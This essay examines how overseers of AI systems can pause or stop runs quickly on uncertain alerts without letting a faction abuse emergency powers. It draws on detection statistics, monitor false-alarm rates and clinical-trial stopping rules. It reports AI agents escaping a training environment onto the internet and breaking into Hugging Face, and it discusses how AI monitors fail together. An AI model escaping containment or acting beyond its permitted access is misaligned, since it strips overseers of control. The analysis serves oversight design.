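# Speed and Deliberation in AI Safety Emergencies: How Overseers Can Act Fast Without Handing Power to a Faction

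## Overseers, emergencies and the two ways to get it wrong

People who run or supervise powerful AI systems sometimes have to decide whether to stop one before they know that anything is wrong. An escalation procedure settles in advance who decides, on what evidence, and who checks the decision afterwards. For example, a monitoring system might raise an alert at night that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own by operating software) may be acting outside its limits. The duty officer can stop the run, but this wastes hours of time on very expensive computers and delays the team waiting for the results, and by morning the alert may turn out to be a fault in the monitor. If the alert is correct, though, the agent continues acting outside its limits for as long as the officer waits.

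OpenAI staff faced a decision of this kind on 20 September 2026, after an agent in a closed training environment reached the public internet. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The company expected the run to stop automatically, but the agent kept running for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until somebody manually shut down that one run. OpenAI then halted most of its frontier research. It stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), work was to resume only once the company had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system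 to find remaining gaps.

### Who the overseers are

An overseer is anyone with authority to stop or restrain an AI developer or its systems. The duty officer is usually the fastest to act and the most junior. A safety committee, a standing group of senior staff who review risks, can hold back a release or halt work across several teams, but its members must first meet and read the evidence, which takes hours at best. Executives can order nearly anything inside the company with a phone call, but they are also responsible for the schedule that the order would disrupt. A board of directors can overrule or dismiss the executives, but directors mostly work part-time, depend on management for information, and need notice and a vote to act.

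Regulators normally begin by asking questions and issue orders weeks or months later. Ministers can act within a day if a statute already gives them the power. Otherwise, they can only use persuasion or an older law written for another purpose.

In the second half of 2026, American politicians argued over who should hold this power. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let homeland security officials order a company to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk, according to Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's competing bill would leave companies in control of the switch, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September, Stan reports. That month, California's governor told state officials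 to advance their own kill switch and check regularly that it works. The House bill was not yet law in late November, when Lieu, by then chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

China had moved earlier, at least on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Governments should prepare in advance mainly to save time. Researchers at Chatham House judge that governments would probably be too slow if they had to improvise in an AI crisis, and that ready-made tools would let them act quickly if they had the political will.

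Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, do not count as overseers in this sense. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, note that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The paper defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the step, all while intervention can still change the outcome. Few overseers can do all four. A duty officer can detect a problem and stop the system but has little standing to challenge the decision to train the model at all, while a board has that standing but sees almost nothing directly. A good part of any escalation procedure therefore consists of ways to pass information up and authority down quickly.

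### The ladder of interventions

The Kill Switch Act would require developers of AI systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Throttling means slowing a system or limiting what it may do. These three measures are the lower and middle steps in an escalation that ends with measures against people. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a company that has prepared.

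| Intervention | Who usually orders it | Time to take effect | What a reversal restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle a system | Duty officer or an automatic rule | Seconds to minutes | Nearly everything |
| Cut off one account | Duty officer | Seconds to minutes | Access, though not the user's lost time |
| Pause a training run or a test | Duty officer or research lead | Under a minute if the stop works, hours if it fails | The run, from its last saved copy |
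| Pause a deployed model | Executives, or a government by order | Minutes to hours on the company's own servers | The service, though perhaps not all the customers |
| Suspend an executive | Board | Hours to days | Title and access, though perhaps not authority |
| Remove an executive | Board | Days, often longer to settle | Little, short of reappointment |

The technical part of an intervention can be very fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. But the 35 seconds don't include the time an officer spends before the decision wondering whether the alert is real, looking for someone senior, or waiting for an automatic stop that never comes.

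Deployed models are harder to stop. Stan, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, notes that large models run across data centres in many countries, that engineers build those centres to avoid any single point of failure, and that the developer may not control all of them. If somebody has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a pause by the developer won't stop the copy. Delay can also remove containment as an option. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

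Quick measures are usually easy to undo, so someone who must act on little evidence can make do with them. One exception is pausing a deployed model that a hospital or power company relies on. The pause takes minutes to order and can be lifted, but the outage may cause permanent harm.

The step from systems to people is bigger than it looks in the table. Suspending an executive does not stop an agent, so it makes sense as an emergency measure only when the executive is obstructing the response, for instance by forbidding staff to stop a run or by hiding evidence from the board. An overseer who responds to a technical alarm by acting against a person has to explain why acting against the system would not have been enough. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and the government order over Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 were both on the upper rungs, where mistakes do the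 most harm.

An overseer can also have a power and not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how bank supervisors escalate from a question to a warning to an order, with everyone knowing the next step before it is needed. They cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

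### False alarms, missed alarms and factional abuse

A suspected emergency is a situation in which serious harm may be under way or close but the evidence is incomplete. The incomplete evidence gives the overseer a reason to deliberate, and the possible harm makes it risky to wait for more facts.

Legal definitions of an emergency tend to overlook that officials may have to act before the facts are established. The Kill Switch Act would let officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which, by Rozen's account of the text, means that a model has carried out a risky action its developer did not intend. But at the moment of the alert, nobody has established what the agent did, let alone what the developer intended. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* handles the problem better. Its framework assesses most incidents against a set of criteria, but escalates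 a few kinds immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. The stated reason is that the time to intervene is short and no single party can see the whole path to harm.

Such agreement is still rare. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across companies' published safety frameworks. Participants in the European crisis simulations that RAND describes in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* listed pre-agreed escalation thresholds among their priorities.

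An overseer facing a suspected emergency can err by acting when there is no emergency (a false alarm) or by failing to act when there is one (a missed alarm). OpenAI's engineers came close to a textbook missed alarm when they saw some unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only in a July audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies should measure this lag. False alarms are harder to find in the record, partly because a pause that works can look the same afterwards as one that nobody needed, since nothing happens in either case.

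An overseer who stops runs on weaker evidence will miss fewer emergencies but halt more harmless work. Better monitoring can reduce both errors, but an officer has to decide with the monitoring already in place. Both errors are also defined by their outcomes, which are a poor guide to whether the decision was sound. If an officer stops runs that each have a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm, about nine in ten stops will be false alarms, even though every decision to stop may have been right.

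Factional abuse is the use of an emergency power to gain control, settle a dispute or harm a rival, whether or not the alarm is sincere. It is a separate problem from false alarms, which can be honest mistakes, as when a duty officer misreads a log and stops a harmless run. Better detection would help prevent such mistakes, but it would not stop a director from using a real security breach to force out an opponent who had no part in it.

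### Why motive is a poor test

Asking why somebody raised the alarm is a poor safeguard against factional abuse, because the same person often has both a sincere concern and a factional interest. Suppose a head of safety has argued for months that another team's model is dangerous, and an alert comes in about that model. The head of safety believes the alert, but would also win the argument if the model were stopped, and perhaps gain the other team's budget. Nobody, quite possibly including the head of safety, can say how much each motive mattered.

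Investigating the motive behind an alarm also takes time that the overseer may not have, and it lets the accused team dismiss any alarm as politics. Even knowing the motive would do little to establish whether the alarm is correct, because a rival with a grudge may be the only person who looked closely enough to find the fault, and a colleague with no stake can misread a log.

Companies, too, can have mixed interests. According to TechSpot, Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development until safeguards caught up, and the call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A joint slowdown could protect the public, but it could also spare competing companies the expense of racing each other. An observer cannot tell from the lawsuit alone which of these explains the call.

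Staff at the leading companies already disagree about whether they are in an emergency. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and describes many employees who no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Axios they fear executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even to its own disadvantage. Axios does not report how many employees hold each view. In a company divided like this, each side could sincerely see the other's use of an emergency power, or its refusal to use one, as a factional move.

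Overseers therefore have to rely on procedure where judgements of character fail. Their basic tool is the provisional pause, a short, reversible halt while people check the facts. The first actor is the person or body allowed to order a provisional measure, such as a pause, without asking anyone else. The measure lapses at its expiry unless a separate body, the confirming body, renews it.

In the case of the night alert, the duty officer might pause the run at two in the morning. The pause would expire after 24 hours unless a safety committee that excludes the officer voted to extend it. This would let an officer acting in good faith pause the run without permission or proof, while limiting the delay a spiteful officer could cause a rival team to one day. The committee could examine the logs without judging the officer's reasons. Work would resume if the committee did nothing, so anyone who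 wanted a longer halt would have to make the case for it.

Each part of the procedure can fail. If the first actor's friends fill the confirming body, its approval is not an independent check. If the committee cannot read the logs in a day, a justified pause may lapse, and the procedure will have caused a missed alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it." Somebody must write down what counts as grounds for a pause, and that person gains some of the influence the procedure takes from the first actor.

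Other fields have worked on these problems for much longer. In clinical trials, an independent data monitoring board watches the results as they accumulate and can advise stopping the trial, usually by thresholds its members accepted before they saw any data. Fire services and other emergency responders use incident command, which puts one person, the incident commander, in charge of the response whatever their normal rank. Emergency constitutions, the parts of a constitution that deal with war, revolt and disaster, let a government take extraordinary powers at once and commonly require a legislature to approve them within a fixed time.

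## When acting early is worth the cost

An officer who receives a night alert can compare the cost of carrying on with the cost of stopping. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *L* the loss for each hour the run continues if it is real, and *c* the cost of an hour's pause. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pL* an hour, because the loss occurs only if the emergency is real. Pausing costs *c* either way. So a pause pays when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

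*p* > *c*/*L*

Suppose a pause costs $1 million an hour in idle computers and delay, and a real emergency would do $50 million of damage an hour. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The threshold for pausing is then a 2% chance of a real emergency. At 3%, the officer should pause, even though the alert is 97% likely to be false.

The formula assumes that the pause prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, perhaps because an agent has already copied itself elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 4%. The threshold also depends on whose losses the overseer counts. A company that would bear a fifth of the damage, with the public bearing the rest, would put *L* at $10 million and wouldn't pause until the chance of the loss reached 10%. This is one reason not to let a company's executives set the threshold alone.

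Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's rule, which is to treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a pause, *H* is *c* and *B* is *L* − *c*, since even a justified pause uses up an hour, so the threshold is again *c*/*L*. The threshold varies greatly between treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near-certainty before they start chemotherapy.

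Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which is easy to do with AI alerts. If *p* is the chance that an agent has exceeded its limits, *L* should be the average loss across all such cases, including the many that cause no harm. If *p* is the chance that serious harm is under way, *L* should be the loss given serious harm. An overseer who combines the smaller *p* from the second definition with the smaller *L* from the first will pause too rarely.

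### What a single alert is worth

The officer still needs a value for *p*. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a real emergency, and the detector flags 95% of real emergencies and 2% of harmless runs. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are real emergencies, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Of the 2,093 alerts, 95 are real, so the chance that an alert is a real emergency is about 4.5%. There are about 21 false alarms for each true one, mainly because harmless runs are so much more common.

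Since 4.5% is above the 2% threshold, the officer should pause. Pausing for an hour at each of the 2,093 alerts would cost about $2.1 billion and prevent about $4.75 billion of damage. But the policy would look foolish for long stretches, because more than a third of the time the next 21 alerts would all be false.

Real detectors are often worse than the invented one. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for agents that had started following an attacker's planted instructions. When 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, one of their better detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the example's rate of one in 1,000, about 0.4% of its alerts would be true, too few to justify a pause under the simple rule. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026) flagged 95.4% of rogue agents and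 5.6% of the other agents. In its test set, where 8.1% of cases were rogue, 60% of its alerts were true. At one in 1,000, 1.7% would be true, just short of the 2% threshold. To reach that threshold at the same base rate, a detector has to flag real emergencies at about 20 times the rate it flags harmless runs.

Serious emergencies may also be much rarer than one run in 1,000. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level from tens of millions of runs, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. The company's own testers caused many of those alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how many cases it misses in real traffic, so *p* is partly a guess.

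Staff time is also a limit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the alarm threshold by how many alerts an operations team can handle. This can conflict with the cost rule, which might favour responding to 200 alerts in a night when the officers have time for only 20. The company must then hire more officers or accept more missed alarms.

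### Why faster detection brings more false alarms

A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to raise true ones. Statisticians study this trade-off in quickest change detection, the problem of noticing as soon as possible that a stream of data has changed.

A standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running score. An observation raises the score if it would be more likely in an emergency than in normal operation, and lowers it otherwise, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a set level. Once an emergency begins, the score climbs at an average rate *D*, which measures how different the emergency data look from normal data. Lowering the alarm level makes the alarm go off sooner, but also makes it more likely that a run of unlucky readings will trigger it when nothing is wrong.

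*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the tradeoff between speed and false alarms with simulated data whose average shifts slightly at the 500th observation. With the alarm level at 2, the method detects the shift 60 observations later. With the level at 1, it would detect the shift much sooner, but it has already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

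A better scoring rule would not remove the trade-off. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay is about |log α|/*D*, where α is the rate of false alarms per observation. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that CUSUM comes close to this minimum. Because of the logarithm, halving the delay means replacing α with its square root. A monitor that takes hourly readings and raises one false alarm a year would then raise one about every four days. To get faster alarms without more false ones, a company has to increase *D* by watching a signal that is more distinctive in an emergency. Unexpected outgoing network traffic might be a better signal than slightly odd wording in an agent's notes.

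### Adding the risk of factional abuse

So far a false alarm has cost only time. Acting on a factional alarm can do further damage that lasts after the facts come out. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is factional and *A* the lasting damage from acting on it if it is. Over *t* hours, acting has an expected cost of *ct* + *qA*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pLt*. Acting therefore pays when

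*p* > *c*/*L* + *qA*/(*Lt*)

The two chances, *p* and *q*, need not add up to one, since a rival's alarm can also be correct.

Suppose *q* is 10%, *A* is $3 billion and *t* is 24 hours. The expected damage from abuse is $300 million, and a real emergency would cost $1.2 billion over the day. The ratio of the two adds 25 percentage points to the threshold, raising it from 2% to about 27%. A single 4.5% alert falls far short of that.

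These numbers might be realistic for removing an executive. The company could lose staff and investors, and a faction that gained control would probably keep it even if the alarm proved false. A one-day pause that expires automatically gives a faction much less. If a spiteful pause did $10 million of lasting harm to a rival team, the threshold would rise only to about 2.1%.

If a pause already prevents 90% of the loss, removing the executive can save at most another $5 million an hour. The abuse term alone is then 250%, so removal would not be justified even if the emergency were certain to be real. The case for removal is much stronger if the executive is blocking the pause, because the full loss is then at stake, and it grows stronger the longer the obstruction would last. If nothing else could stop the damage for ten days, the threshold would fall to 4.5%. An accuser who wants an executive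 gone therefore has a reason to exaggerate how long the danger would last, so a board should ask what else could stop the harm sooner.

### What deliberation buys

The main benefit of deliberation is better evidence. Suppose the officer runs a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The second test flags about 90 of the 95 real emergencies and about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. The chance of a real emergency after two alerts is 90 in 130, or about 69%, which exceeds even the 27% threshold. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.24% and work can resume.

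Pausing during the second test reduces the cost of waiting for its result. Suppose the test takes an hour and a real emergency would otherwise continue for 24 hours. After one alert, carrying on without a pause has an expected cost of $54 million, and pausing for the whole day costs $24 million. Pausing for an hour and extending the pause only if the second test also raises an alert costs about $5 million, including the damage from emergencies that the second test misses.

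In this example, pausing for an hour to run the test has the lowest expected loss for any starting chance between about 0.13% and 29%. These limits match the two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which Pauker and Kassirer extended their reasoning to diagnostic tests. Below the "testing" threshold a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. The lower limit is well under 2% because a short pause can lead to a better decision about the remaining 23 hours. By this reckoning, an alarm from even the weaker real detectors could justify an hour's pause for a check, if a good enough second test existed.

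The jump to 69% depends heavily on the monitors' false alarms being independent. Two monitors that read the same faulty log tend to be wrong together. If each has a false-alarm rate *f*, and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, the chance that both wrongly flag the same harmless run is *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a more general form of this formula for two AI models that accept the same false claim. With *f* at 2%, the first term is only 0.04%, so even a small correlation greatly raises the chance of a shared false alarm.

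| Correlation between false alarms | Chance of a real emergency after two alerts |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 69% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.26 | 14% |
| 0.36 | 11% |
| 1 (the second test repeats the first) | 4.5% |

The values 0.26 and 0.36 come from Gorbett and colleagues, who compared readings of the internal states of 15 models as they judged the same factual claims. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Judging facts differs from watching agents, so the correlation between two monitors could be higher or lower. But any value much above 0.1 would leave the evidence short of the 27% needed to remove the executive, and getting the second monitor from another developer might not help much.

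Other studies also find that AI models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Adding more monitors doesn't easily solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

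*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption that tests are independent only when they are based on different biology, such as an examination for visible tissue damage and a genetic test for the infection. An AI company could similarly check an alert about an agent's written reasoning against network records, or have an engineer inspect the server. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, including probes of a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. How much protection the layers add depends largely on whether they fail on the same cases.

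### The objection from unlimited stakes

The cost rule fails if *L* has no limit. Suppose a director alleges that a model could kill everyone, and the board treats that loss as infinite. Then *c*/*L* and the term for abuse are both zero, so any allegation with a chance of being true would justify any action against anyone.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this problem. A mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that paying still has the higher expected value. In Balfour's later version, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. A board that followed the formula without limits could be tricked in the same way.

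One reply is to limit the scope and duration of the response. If a 24-hour pause would stop the alleged catastrophe while people check the allegation, the size of the catastrophe is no extra reason to remove an executive. The director could repeat it the next day, so renewing the pause should require new evidence.

A minimum standard of evidence offers more protection. The board could refuse to act on any allegation, however terrible, unless it came with something like a log entry or a test that others could repeat. An accuser can easily make the alleged loss as large as they like, but producing a convincing log is harder. The drawback is that the board will sometimes ignore a true warning because nobody can yet support it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that both recklessness and timidity about small chances of huge payoffs have uncomfortable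 implications. "Reckless" theories rank an arbitrarily tiny chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite one. Under "timid" theories, a vastly larger payoff sometimes cannot make up for a slightly smaller chance. If board members may be rivals, some timidity about drastic measures seems the better mistake, though an hour's pause can require much weaker evidence.

The estimate of *L* may also be wrong. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected values when planning for future muggings. Overseers should do the same, and should remember that a drastic response might carry extreme risks too, such as putting a more reckless faction in charge. If they treat the stakes on both sides as infinite, the formula no longer gives an answer.

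European regulators have had to set similar limits on the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before the science is settled. Guidelines from the European Commission (2000) require such measures to be proportionate, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as new data arrive. One aim was to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism, the trade equivalent of factional abuse. Majone (2002), a critic of the principle, thought it deeply ambiguous and open to this misuse. The guidelines also let a measure continue as long as the data are incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept. This would be a poor rule for an AI company, because the evidence may stay incomplete for months and a faction could keep a rival's project closed the whole time.

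### When people learn that alarms work

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but *q* may change once staff know that an alarm reliably stops a run, because some may raise one to delay a rival.

In the worked example, 95 of 2,093 alerts are real. If staff added about 2,650 groundless alarms, more than half of all alarms would be factional and only 2% would be real. Beyond that point, pausing at each alarm would no longer be worthwhile, and the 95 real emergencies would go unanswered along with the false alarms. For the executive in the example, the threshold for removal rises by 2.5 percentage points for each percentage point of *q*. Once *q* passes about 39%, no evidence of an emergency, however strong, would justify removal.

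A company can reduce this problem by recording automatic alerts separately from personal complaints, so that a wave of groundless complaints doesn't make officers distrust the detector. It can also keep pauses short, which makes them less useful to a faction. Punishing everyone whose alarm proves false would lower *q* too, but it would discourage honest people from reporting a 4.5% chance, and the company needs those reports in this example.

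## Setting thresholds in advance: clinical trial boards

If overseers choose the threshold for a pause only after an alert comes in, they can raise it to protect a friend's project or lower it to stop a rival's. Medical researchers have a similar problem. Somebody has to check whether a drug is killing patients, but a company testing its own drug wants the trial to succeed, and the doctors running the trial may already believe in the treatment. Since the 1960s, many trials have left this check to a data monitoring board that agrees on its rules in advance.

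### How a board works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the procedure in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). A board starts with a written charter listing the questions it will answer, the recommendations it can make, its meeting schedule and the data it will see. Members should agree to the charter before anyone analyses results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter should also forbid the board from redesigning the trial after seeing which group is doing better. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, but many of its principles reflect established practice, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

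The sponsor, usually a drug company or public agency, normally chooses the board's members. A board typically has three to nine outside experts, including one or two statisticians, and meets once or twice a year, according to lecture notes in the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023). The FDA recommends that members have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee for serving. It also advises against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment. A similar rule at an AI company would exclude a head of safety who had long opposed another team's model, regardless of motive. But the people who know a field best have often worked with the sponsor, so the FDA warns against defining independence too rigidly.

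In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. An independent statistician compares the patients who are taking it with those who aren't, and shows the results only to the board. If the company sponsoring the trial saw disappointing early results, it might be tempted to change how it runs or analyses the trial.

Board meetings often have an open and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, missing data and relevant news from other trials. They then leave, and the members and the statistician discuss the comparison between the trial groups in private. The board keeps separate minutes for each session.

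Afterwards the board sends the sponsor a recommendation, sharing only the confidential data the sponsor needs to act on it. The board usually recommends continuing as planned, but it can also recommend changing the trial, suspending enrolment until it resolves a doubt, or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, though according to the University of Washington notes, sponsors almost always accept the advice. In some trials a steering group decides instead, as in the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*. Under the reporting standard in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should state in the trial's protocol who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop.

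### Why repeated checks need stricter thresholds

The more often a board checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to be misled by chance. Researchers conventionally call a difference between groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing, a board that tests the accumulating data five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, will wrongly stop about 14% of trials, according to the University of Washington's figures. With ten checks the rate is 19%, and a board that kept checking forever would eventually stop every trial.

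The false-positive rate grows slowly because each test reuses the data from earlier ones, and it would grow faster if the data were new each time. If an AI company's safety committee tested each week's new data on a model's behaviour at the 5% level, it would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks.

Klim McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page article in 1974. But most trial statisticians did not favour conservative thresholds until the late 1990s or early 2000s, according to Gluud and Thorlund (2025) in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

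These thresholds use the z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. If the drug does nothing, a single test has a 5% chance of a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. The Haybittle–Peto method sets a much higher threshold, usually 3 or more, for every interim check and about 1.96 for the final one. It is simple and works regardless of when the checks take place. However, the sudden drop in the threshold can lead to odd decisions. A score of 3.0 at the fourth check might not be enough to stop the trial, while a score of 2.5 at the end would count as proof.

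The O'Brien–Fleming method lowers the threshold with each check. At check *i* out of *k*, the threshold is *C*√(*k*/*i*), where *C* is about 2.04 for five checks. The first threshold is therefore 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, which only a very large early difference would cross. This caution makes sense because early results come from few patients, who may not be typical of those who enrol later.

O'Brien and Fleming assumed a fixed number of evenly spaced checks, but real boards meet when their members are free. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a more flexible method that they had developed in the 1980s. It treats the 5% false-positive rate as a budget to spend over the trial. Researchers choose in advance how much of the budget the board may have spent by the time a fraction *t* of the expected data has arrived. To imitate O'Brien–Fleming, the amount spent on false findings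 of benefit is

α(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(2.24/√*t*)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This reaches 2.5% at the end of the trial, and the other 2.5% covers false findings of harm. At each check, the statistician finds the boundary that would spend exactly the newly available part of the budget.

In the University of Washington's example, nobody has to choose the board's meeting dates in advance. Researchers expect 200 deaths by the end of the trial. If the board first meets after 58 deaths, the boundary is 4.00. If it next meets after 110, the boundary is 2.81, and the final boundary is 1.97.

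The table compares the boundaries for five evenly spaced checks. Its version of Haybittle–Peto requires a probability below 0.1% at interim checks and comes from Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*.

| Share of data collected | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming | Lan–DeMets (O'Brien–Fleming type) | Lan–DeMets budget spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
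| 20% | 3.29 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 0.0001% |
| 40% | 3.29 | 3.23 | 3.36 | 0.08% |
| 60% | 3.29 | 2.63 | 2.68 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 3.29 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.4% |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.03 | 5% |

Strict early boundaries require few extra patients. In another of the lecture's examples, a trial needs 165 patients per group without interim checks and 168 with four O'Brien–Fleming-type checks. An alternative by Stuart Pocock uses about the same boundary at every check, which makes early stopping easier but raises the number to 195. Pocock later recommended against it.

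A board with flexible meeting dates could abuse them by calling an extra meeting whenever the results came close to a boundary. DeMets and Lan report that someone trying as hard as possible to exploit the method could double the false-positive rate. But with the most commonly used budgets, even carefully timed meetings raised the rate no more than could happen by accident. An AI company could use the same idea to limit what a project's opponents gain by demanding a new review after every bad day.

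Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat the boundaries as guidelines rather than binding rules, and not to read them in isolation. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, the z-score at the board's sixth check was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. Before ending the trial, the board discussed at length whether stopping would leave doctors unsure how many years patients should take the drug.

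### Why stopping for harm takes less evidence

According to the FDA, boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The two possible mistakes have different consequences, as they do for the officer deciding whether to pause a run. Wrongly stopping for harm may delay a useful drug, while wrongly stopping for benefit may lead doctors to give a useless drug to thousands of people. Patients in the trial are also taking the risk now, and the board doesn't need to prove that the drug kills people before stopping the trial.

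But if a drug seems to be preventing deaths and may also cause a serious side effect, the FDA thinks a board may want firmer evidence about the side effect, because stopping would deprive patients of the benefit. A hospital that relies on an AI model could make the same argument against pausing it hastily. In most cases, though, an AI company could reasonably require less evidence to pause a model than to clear it for release.

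### The heart drugs that killed patients

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient until they found one that suppressed the irregular beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to either that drug or a matching placebo.

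Some doctors were so sure of the drugs that they thought it unethical to give patients a placebo. The investigators planned to test only for benefit. According to *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, they reasoned that proving harm was not their main aim and that a board would be unlikely to let a trial continue long enough to prove it. The board asked for a stricter test of benefit and later added an equally strict boundary for harm.

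In September 1988 the board saw that 3 of 576 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, against 19 of 571 in the other. Members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and they decided to continue the trial either way. According to the University of Washington notes, the z-score of −3.43 would have crossed the harm boundary of −3.22 under the plan the board had just approved.

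By April 1989 the counts were 13 and 35, and the z-score of −3.22 was beyond the new boundary of −2.97. The board then learned that the 35 were in the drug group. Its members were shocked and looked for another explanation, but staff had tested the pills and found no mislabelling, the two groups had similar patients, and the harm was not limited to one type of patient. The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

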